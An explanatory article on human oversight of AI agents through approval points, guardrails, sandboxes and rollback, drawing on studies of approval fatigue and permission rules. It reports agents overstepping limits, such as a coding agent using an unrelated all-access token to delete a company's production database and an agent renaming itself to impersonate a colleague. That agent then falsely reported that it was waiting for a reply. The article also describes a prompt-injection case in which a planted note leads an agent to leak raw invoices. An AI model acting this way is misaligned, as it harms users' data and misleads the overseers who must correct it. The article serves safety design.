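# Guardrails, Approval Points and Rollback: Human Oversight of Multi-Step AI Agents

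## How multi-step agents act and where people can intervene

Human oversight of AI agents means directing, limiting, checking and, where necessary, reversing what AI systems do when they operate software as well as produce text. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through software and reading the result. Agents edit files, update databases, issue payments and send email faster than a person can check each step. One way to supervise them is to approve every action. Another is to build oversight into the system's design, using three main instruments. Guardrails are limits that software outside the agent enforces. Approval points are steps where the agent must stop until a person says yes or no. Rollback is any procedure that removes the effects of actions already taken.

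### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or produces a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as running a command or reading a file. The harness executes each tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

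The model only produces text. The harness turns some of that text into actions, such as editing a file or accessing a bank account, so other software or a person can intervene before the harness carries out each action. Each new prompt also contains the earlier calls and their results, so a wrong conclusion from step 12 can still be in the prompt at step 300. When that history grows too long for the model to process at once, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which can still include the error.

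The order of an agent's steps is not fixed in advance. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip by transcribing each photo, extracting the amount, picking a category and submitting the claim. If the company's system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the cap in the expense policy before trying again. Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and treats each as a possible place for control. For example, the harness can require confirmation before any submission, and an agent without a submission tool can read receipts but cannot file them. A workflow is the whole chain of tool calls that serves one task, whether one agent makes them or several.

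### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

When a chatbot misunderstands a refund policy, it produces a false sentence that the reader can still check, but an agent with the same misunderstanding pays out the money. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mistake in dialogue often remains only text, while a mistake in live software can become a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer. Such actions change the world state, meaning everything outside the agent that its actions can alter, as opposed to the text in its own working memory. The size of an action is a poor guide to its effect, since one click can confirm a destructive operation.

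Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 agent actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. The renaming was overreach, an action beyond what the user had asked for or authorized, and wiping the agent's memory would not have undone it.

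In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company has an agent move 200 customers to a new subscription plan overnight. For each customer, the agent edits a billing record, issues a partial refund, changes access rights and sends an email, which makes 800 tool calls in total. Customers who prepaid for a year should keep their old features until the year ends and receive a smaller refund, but the agent misreads this rule and treats all 30 of them like everyone else. By morning, 30 billing records are wrong, 30 refunds are too large, 30 customers have lost features they paid for, and 30 emails have confirmed the mistake to them. None of these 120 wrong calls produced an error message. The company can correct the billing records more easily than it can recall the emails.

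### How errors accumulate

In the simplest model of a long task, an agent gets each step right with the same probability *p*, independently of the other steps. The probability that it gets *t* steps in a row right is then *p*^*t*. At 99% per step, the agent gets 100 steps in a row right about 37% of the time.

| Reliability per step | All 100 steps right | All 800 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.03% |
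| 99.9% | 90% | 45% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 92% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the longest task an agent can complete with probability *s* is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is its reliability on each step. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in per-step reliability makes the feasible workflow ten times longer. The derivation assumes that *p* stays constant, that steps are independent and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

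*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared several shapes of decline and found that the geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the result is evidence about the shape of the decline, not about how reliable agents are now. But *p* was not constant, since average accuracy per step in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

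Researchers disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure generally rises or falls during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk stays constant, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* after a new analysis suggested that the risk falls. Zhao (2026) replies in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot settle the question, because they compare different tasks. If each task had its own constant risk, the long tasks that agents complete would mostly be the low-risk ones, and risk would appear to fall during a task even though it had not. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish a real decline from this effect. In one release of data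 from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, such runs suggest a rising risk for five frontier models, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify.

The assumption that errors are independent is more damaging for oversight. If each of the 800 subscription calls had its own 1% chance of error, about eight would go wrong, affecting about eight customers, with no common cause. The 120 wrong calls in the example all happened because the agent interpreted the rule once and then applied that interpretation thirty times.

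Several experiments show that errors cluster, for different reasons. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numerical values assigned to words, a task that needs no planning, then rewrote the history to include a chosen share of wrong sums. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were just as susceptible. Models that reason before answering did not show the effect, so it probably explains little about the best current agents. Reasoning helps less when a model misreads a rule, because careful work from a false premise gives the same wrong result every time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same question. Models that behaved consistently on hard questions were scored wrong in 52 of 61 cases, although some of those scores were due to the marking method.

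Different systems can also make the same errors. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examines cases in which one of 14 fast decision systems had every fact right but still chose the wrong action. Of these errors, 56% occurred in situations where at least half the systems failed in the same way, compared with 16% expected by chance. A second agent that checks the first may therefore miss its errors.

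The misreading that leads to a failure tends to come early. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace 95 failed runs and found that the original fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through, while the visible symptom appeared much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These shares rely on the language model's tracing and come only from failed runs, so they do not describe agents at large.

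For a given average error rate, clustering of errors makes flawless runs more common and bad runs worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly treats independent compounding as a useful null model and describes real runs as tending either to go fine or to derail badly. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also infers that step errors are positively correlated, but concludes that correlation makes long tasks far more likely to fail. That would follow if reliability dropped before anything had gone wrong, but clustering alone makes failure less likely at the same average error rate.

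It also affects what a spot check can find. Someone who checks ten of the 200 customers at random has about an 81% chance of picking at least one of the 30, compared with roughly 34% if eight unrelated errors were spread across eight customers. That person may still not recognise the refund as wrong.

### Four kinds of oversight work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. They found four kinds of oversight work, two of which developers do before the agent starts.

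People can control an agent in advance through settings, lists of forbidden actions and files of standing instructions. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete; another developer used the default mode and had barely looked at the configuration. Several felt they had little real control, and one remarked that the agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. Nothing outside the agent enforces a written instruction, so it is not a guardrail. In the subscription job, the company would set a cap on the size of a refund in advance.

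In joint planning, the developer and agent draft the approach together and split the task into small pieces that the developer can test separately. It is hard to know how much to spell out, since what is obvious to a person may not be obvious to an agent. Catching the misread rule at this stage saves the most work, but the developer can do so only if the plan specifies how the agent will treat prepaid customers. A plan to "apply the refund policy" would look fine even if the agent had misread the rule.

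Live monitoring means following the agent's log or reasoning as it works and stopping it when it strays. The developers rarely did this, and most never looked at the reasoning unprompted. Two found it unreliable to correct the agent mid-task, and one preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

They discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other kind of oversight. They read the changed code, ran tests and sent the agent back to fix what was wrong, then felt obliged to review everything again. To cope with the volume, they took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or a passed test as proof that the code was correct.

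Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interview questions followed the order before, during and after, which partly explains the categories. The tasks were also small, often lasting a minute or less, so there was little to monitor. A developer can usually review code before it reaches a customer, whereas the subscription job's refunds and emails have gone out by the time anyone reviews the overnight run.

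### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* when an action waits for their approval, and *on the loop* when the agent proceeds without waiting but the person watches and can step in. For the subscription job, being in the loop at every step means 800 approvals, which would take more than two hours at ten seconds each, and there is evidence that people miss dangerous actions under such conditions. If the job runs overnight, being on the loop means someone has to stay awake with a readable view of the run and a way to stop it.

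The distinction has older roots in engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and favoured modest computer assistance, with people keeping the higher-level planning and control. Their work led to a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level the human does everything. In the middle the computer acts if the human approves, and one level higher it acts unless the human vetoes in time. At the highest level it acts without involving the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale and warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can require new kinds of coordination from the operator.

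As people gain experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they shift from approving its actions to interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, not a loss of oversight. That is plausible, but users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people catch a harmful action in time.

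Anthropic also studied tool calls by its business customers' agents and found that about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, while only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call in isolation, and nearly half the calls were in software engineering. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and one in four calls in the subscription job does this.

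Approval can also cover more than one action. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews and edits the whole plan before anything happens, and can still interrupt afterwards. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), Anthropic has since announced that from 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team accounts would start by default in a mode where a separate classifier replaces the user in judging each tool call.

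## The argument for designing limits instead of checking each action

The case for moving people from approving single actions to designing an agent's limits rests on four premises:

1. Agents take more actions than people can check.
2. People's checks get worse with repetition.
3. People can settle in advance what they would otherwise decide case by case.
4. People can undo what slips through.

People have too little time to check every action, and their attention fades, but this shows only that checking every action is a weak method. Designed limits are better only if the rules people write in advance work and the remaining mistakes can be reversed.

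### More actions than checks

If each of the 800 tool calls in the overnight subscription job produces an approval prompt that takes 20 seconds to review, the reviewer spends about 4.4 hours on approvals alone.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people take to judge an agent's requests. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of which would have broken an instruction from the user. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

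| What the prompt showed | Median time per decision | Time for 800 prompts | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 3.6 hours | 55% |
| Exact details of the action as well | 23.4 s | 5.2 hours | 43% |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 38.6 s | 8.6 hours | 33% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 7.4 hours | 24% |

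The hours are rough estimates scaled up from a median. But a prompt with enough information to judge the request takes about twice as long to answer as a bare one, and answering 800 detailed prompts fills a working day. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

One employee could get through 4.4 hours of prompts in a long morning, and changing 200 accounts by hand would probably take longer. But approvals use up much of the time the agent saves, and the time spent on them grows with each additional agent.

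Many agents also run for fewer steps than this one before a person intervenes. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ten prompts at 20 seconds each take a little over three minutes, so people can check every step of runs that short. But the runs may be short because people have to check them, in which case the figure reflects the limit that checking puts on agents and does not refute it. People already supervise longer work less closely. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

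Counting tool calls also overstates the number of decisions. The subscription job applies one policy 200 times, so a single check on how the agent read that policy would have been more useful than 800 clicks. The shortage of time therefore supports using a few well-placed checks as much as it supports using none.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless. Testing whether people still read the prompts requires planting a dangerous one.

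*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which replaces the user's approval with a classifier's, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943.

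Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers let about 83% of the commands through even early on. They may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work, found the commands hard to read, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter.

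The last possibility is a serious limit on the experiment. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also sells the product and published the result to support making auto mode the default. It gives no figure for how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also does not say whether it randomized the number of prompts before the dangerous one. If it did not, the cases where the dangerous prompt came late may include more testers who click quickly.

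Anthropic also has some evidence from real work that agrees with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect who uses which setting. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

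Other researchers find similar habits. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% that they approved by default. People tend to overstate their care in such answers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, such as a request to run a setup script whose contents the user could not see. Reports of harm cannot show how often prompts work, but these show two ways they fail. Repetition is directly to blame only for the first, where users switch the prompts off.

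*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core weakness of step-by-step oversight. It also cites work at Google DeepMind on how attackers could cause this fatigue on purpose, or show a tired reviewer a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

### Whether better checks would solve the problem

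People who check badly do not always get worse with repetition, at least when they learn about their mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 programmers completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests did not reveal. The programmers fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. But their success rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had done. However, six tasks are far fewer than 50 prompts, and reviewing finished code is different work from approving a command.

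The same study suggests that extra vigilance after a visible failure is short-lived. Programmers caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups were small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after correcting for difficulty.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that supervising agents wears people down, and argue that long use also erodes the skills that supervision requires. But they conclude that developers have built systems around the agent's needs and should instead build them around the attention and judgement of the person in charge. Developers could add deliberate friction at important moments and design interfaces that help people regain their understanding of what is happening. Employers could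 rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. On this view, poor results from today's prompts are evidence of flaws in those prompts rather than in human supervision itself.

The figures from Hossain and colleagues support this position, since better prompts were associated with less than half as many unsafe approvals. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it around consequences was uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 points and a range that included no effect. But volunteers using the best prompt still approved 24% of the unsafe requests, took twice as long as with the plain one, and turned down slightly more harmless requests. Redesigned prompts can therefore improve a small number of important approvals, but they make the shortage of time worse if every action needs approval.

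As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve its actions automatically more often and also interrupt it more often. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight requires people to be in a position to intervene, and that a legal duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Among its own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so some of the checking has moved from the user to the agent.

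This is better evidence about what people prefer than about what is safe. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, so some of the shift is users changing a setting they disliked. Software is also unusually easy to test, and a wrong refund is much harder for someone watching the agent to catch than a failed test.

### Settling decisions in advance

People who cannot judge 800 actions one at a time might instead answer a few general questions beforehand and let software apply the answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background.

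Every participant supervised the same simulated assistant through one day of email, a trip to the airport and an evening of tidying up. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a ride for $35. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

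Yan compared three permission designs. The first group approved or denied each of the 18 actions. In the second, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they chose to allow the actions, be asked each time, or forbid them. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

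| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Automated review with referral | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from automated review was 14.5 points, which was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups let most of the necessary actions through. The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but setting them up took time, so the total time saved was too small to be reliable.

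Participants mostly used the rules to postpone decisions. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to users as prompts, and users approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran because a rule allowed them.

The definite rules, "allow" and "never", did better. Together they decided 46 overreach actions and blocked 31 (67%), while people prompted under an "ask" rule blocked 33%. The comparison is not a fair test, because people who choose "never" may be stricter in general, and their rules also blocked 11 actions that the task needed. Still, it shows that the weakness was in the rules that left the decision open.

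It is also unclear why people approved so much. Those with "ask" rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. The strictest people chose "never" and so didn't see the prompts, which may explain part of the gap. It cannot explain all of it, because the rule-writing group's approval rate is still 54% if we assume that users would have refused every action that a definite rule decided. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the dangerous decisions, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

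The categories may have been too coarse. A rule against spending money would have blocked the ride to the airport along with the lounge pass, so "ask" was a sensible answer. This explanation fits private information less well. "Never" would have blocked both overreach actions in that category and nothing useful, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Like most people who write rules for an agent, however, they could not know in advance what would come up.

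The study was also limited to a single scripted day with no real money or messages, and its three designs differed in several ways at once. Yan added later recruits to fill the rule-writing group, although the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the people assigned before that. In a separate technical test, a language model that sorted real tools into such categories missed 14% of the tools that a simulated "never" rule should have stopped.

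People who work with agents professionally seem to have firmer limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give one full administrator rights. But people don't always keep to the limits they state. Before Yan's simulated day began, participants answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had said "never" later received a prompt for that action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

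Professionals also write overly permissive rules. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. It counts 5% who allow every command and another 43% who allow, for example, any command that begins with "python". A Python program can delete files as easily as any other command, so the two rules are almost equally permissive. The users who wrote such rules seem to have wanted the prompts to stop. For the same reason, Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A product that turned a user's approvals into standing rules could make the effects of fatigue permanent.

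Even a sensible rule can fail if it checks each action separately. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note in a document misleads the agent into copying the raw invoices into a report and asking to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and sending files is a permitted action, so simple rules about tools and recipients let the report through. The user had already ruled out sending the raw invoices, but software can enforce that limit only if it tracks where the report's contents came from.

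In the subscription job, a rule about refunds to customers who prepaid for a year would have stopped the 30 wrong payments, but a company that foresaw the misunderstanding could also have explained the policy more clearly to the agent. A limit on the total refunded in one night needs less foresight. Staff can estimate the correct total from the customer list and have the payment system halt the job if the agent exceeds it, whatever the reason. The limit would catch the error only if the 30 excessive refunds pushed the total over it, and it would do nothing about the lost features.

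### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, which makes human approval look nearly useless. But in Yan's study, asking people to approve every action was the best of three designs, and those people blocked 59.6% of overreach.

Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among a long series of routine ones. In Yan's study, by contrast, seven of 18 actions were overreach, so a participant who refused one soon met another. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity for two decades, mostly by asking people to find a target in a picture. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from a distraction does not reliably change.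 It also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets and that the effect is hard to reduce.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation for why people miss rare targets. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In the majority of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. Showing people more real dangers might help if they are demanding too much evidence, but shorter sessions might help more if their minds are wandering.

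Rarity probably explains only part of the gap. In the laboratory, it typically raises the share of missed targets from about 10% to 30–40%, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The laboratory task of finding a letter is also quite different from reading a command.

Session length also matters, but it doesn't fully explain the gap between the two studies. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, and Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% even early in their sessions. The remaining differences are in the people and the task. The testers had to recognise danger in a technical command in the middle of a coding job, in an environment that was not theirs. Yan's participants had only to supervise the assistant, and they spent about eight seconds on each prompt, reading plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages".

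The two studies also count different things as failure. Approving a clearly dangerous command is a mistake for almost anyone, but some of the overreach in Yan's study was arguably helpful. Of the 34 people whose approval was required for every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport. Leaving out that action raises this group's blocking rate to about 68%. Neither experiment varied rarity, wording or stakes separately, so the results can't show how much each contributes.

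In both experiments, a model flagged most of the bad actions and people let many of them through. The model in Yan's automated design referred all seven overreach actions to the user, and users then approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have stopped three of the 11 necessary actions, making the assistant less useful.

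The effect of rarity also means that asking a person to review fewer actions can catch more problems. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. In its model, human attention is limited, and the safest policy refers fewer actions than the maximum. The result comes from a model of a tired reviewer, with no human participants.

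A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures illustrates the idea. If ten of 800 actions are dangerous and evenly spread, and a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the reviewer catches 0.6 of the ten on average. If a filter instead sends the reviewer only 40 prompts, including eight of the ten dangerous actions, the reviewer catches an average of 1.4 at the 17% rate, despite never seeing the other two. The rate might well be higher when one in five prompts is dangerous. Most of the dangerous actions still get through in both cases unless the filter itself can block some.

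### What remains of the argument

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the four premises. In workflows that produce many routine prompts, approving each action takes a lot of effort and catches few problems. A company does better when software enforces definite limits written by people who know the work, and human approval is kept for the few decisions where the prompt shows what the action will lead to. An agent that takes ten steps and then waits for its user does not need this arrangement. The evidence also does not support replacing prompts with a page of settings for ordinary users, since Yan found that user-written rules gave less protection than asking every time. A rule that requires the agent to ask is still an approval point, so its value depends on the person's answer.

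This narrower claim still depends on being able to undo mistakes. The classifier in Anthropic's experiment let 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands through, and people who write limits will not foresee everything. One of the developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues relies on backups and on Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from an agent's errors. Those tools would restore a deleted file but would not recall a sent email. It is an open question whether enough of what agents do can be undone, and this is examined in the later sections on reversibility, snapshots and compensation.

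## Guardrails: rules enforced outside the agent

Software outside the agent enforces a guardrail, so the limit holds even when the model makes a mistake. In the subscription job, the payment system could refuse any refund above $50, whether or not the agent had understood the refund policy. If the company instead writes "never refund more than $50" in the prompt, the limit holds only as long as the model follows it. Guardrails often work together with approval points, where a person decides at the time, because a guardrail can stop the agent and hand the decision to that person.

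Instructions change what agents do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying up a folder, and recorded whether they overreached by doing things nobody had asked for. Claude Code never overreached when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios when that passage was removed. The software around the model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which product ran it. The rates were lowest in OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue. An agent that stops more often also does less, which may explain part of the difference.

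A developer who writes an instruction gets no sign of whether anything enforces it. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, where developers write standing instructions for Claude Code. Only about 4–16% of the security rules that Yan's search found had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. Claude Code has a control for "Never run npm publish", which forbids releasing a software package, but not for "Never put customer secrets in logs", because the software would have to recognise a secret. The search missed about a third of the security rules. Yan also left out checks that developers could program themselves, which could enforce more of their rules.

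### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

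To do so, it needed an access token, which a program uses in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. A single request deleted the production data, which Crane says took nine seconds, and the backups stored with it seemed to be gone too.

Crane says the agent violated explicit safety rules, but the only rule he quotes about destructive actions forbids destructive git commands, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API. His evidence for the violation is the explanation the agent wrote when he asked for one, and models' explanations of their past actions are weak evidence of why they acted. Nothing enforced the rule, whether the agent broke it or acted outside its wording. Crane himself calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

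The accounts also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project and environment, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but none is restricted to managing domains. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion, unless the two environments shared the volume.

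Early reports overstated the permanent loss. Crane's first post said that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and that everything since then was missing. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs) described those months as permanently lost, and Techzine also reported that the company could not fully recover them. But *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive confirmed that the data had been recovered. Crane had publicly attacked Railway the day before, so he had little reason to make it look good. Abdelwahab also says the customer got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete.

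The recovery took 30 minutes once Crane and the chief executive were in touch, but that was two days after the deletion. Meanwhile, customers were arriving at rental companies to collect cars, and Crane spent a day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

A guardrail needs to cover every route to the same operation. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the agent used an older part of the API that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay there.

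### Narrow credentials and separate environments

The strongest guardrails deny the agent the access it would need to do damage. If an agent's token works only in the staging environment, the cloud provider will refuse a request to delete production data, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Nobody has to predict the agent's mistake. But the subscription agent needs access to billing, and a credential that permits correct refunds also permits wrong ones unless the payment service can limit the amount.

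Separating environments helps only if the agent cannot find a production credential while it works in staging. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the cloud version of Claude Code keeps the real git credential away from the agent. The agent sends its git requests to a separate program, which checks each request and then adds the credential. For example, the program checks that the agent is uploading code only to the branch chosen for the task.

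### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits which files a program can change and which network addresses it can reach. The limits also apply to any script or program that the agent starts. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to restrict both files and network access, because a gap in one undermines the other.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work freely within the sandbox's limits and had to ask only before going beyond them. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents.

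A sandbox would do little for the subscription job, where every action takes place in an outside service. If the agent can reach the billing system, the sandbox will not stop it from issuing a wrong refund. At PocketOS, a list of approved network addresses would have stopped the deletion only if it had excluded Railway. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers fixed limits on files, network and execution essential to agent safety. It also reports that Anthropic has had to revise its designs after failures involving connections that the limits permitted.

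### Fixed rules

Fixed rules compare each tool call with a pattern and then refuse it, ask a person or let it run. Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow". The first match decides, even if another matching rule is more specific, according to Anthropic's documentation.

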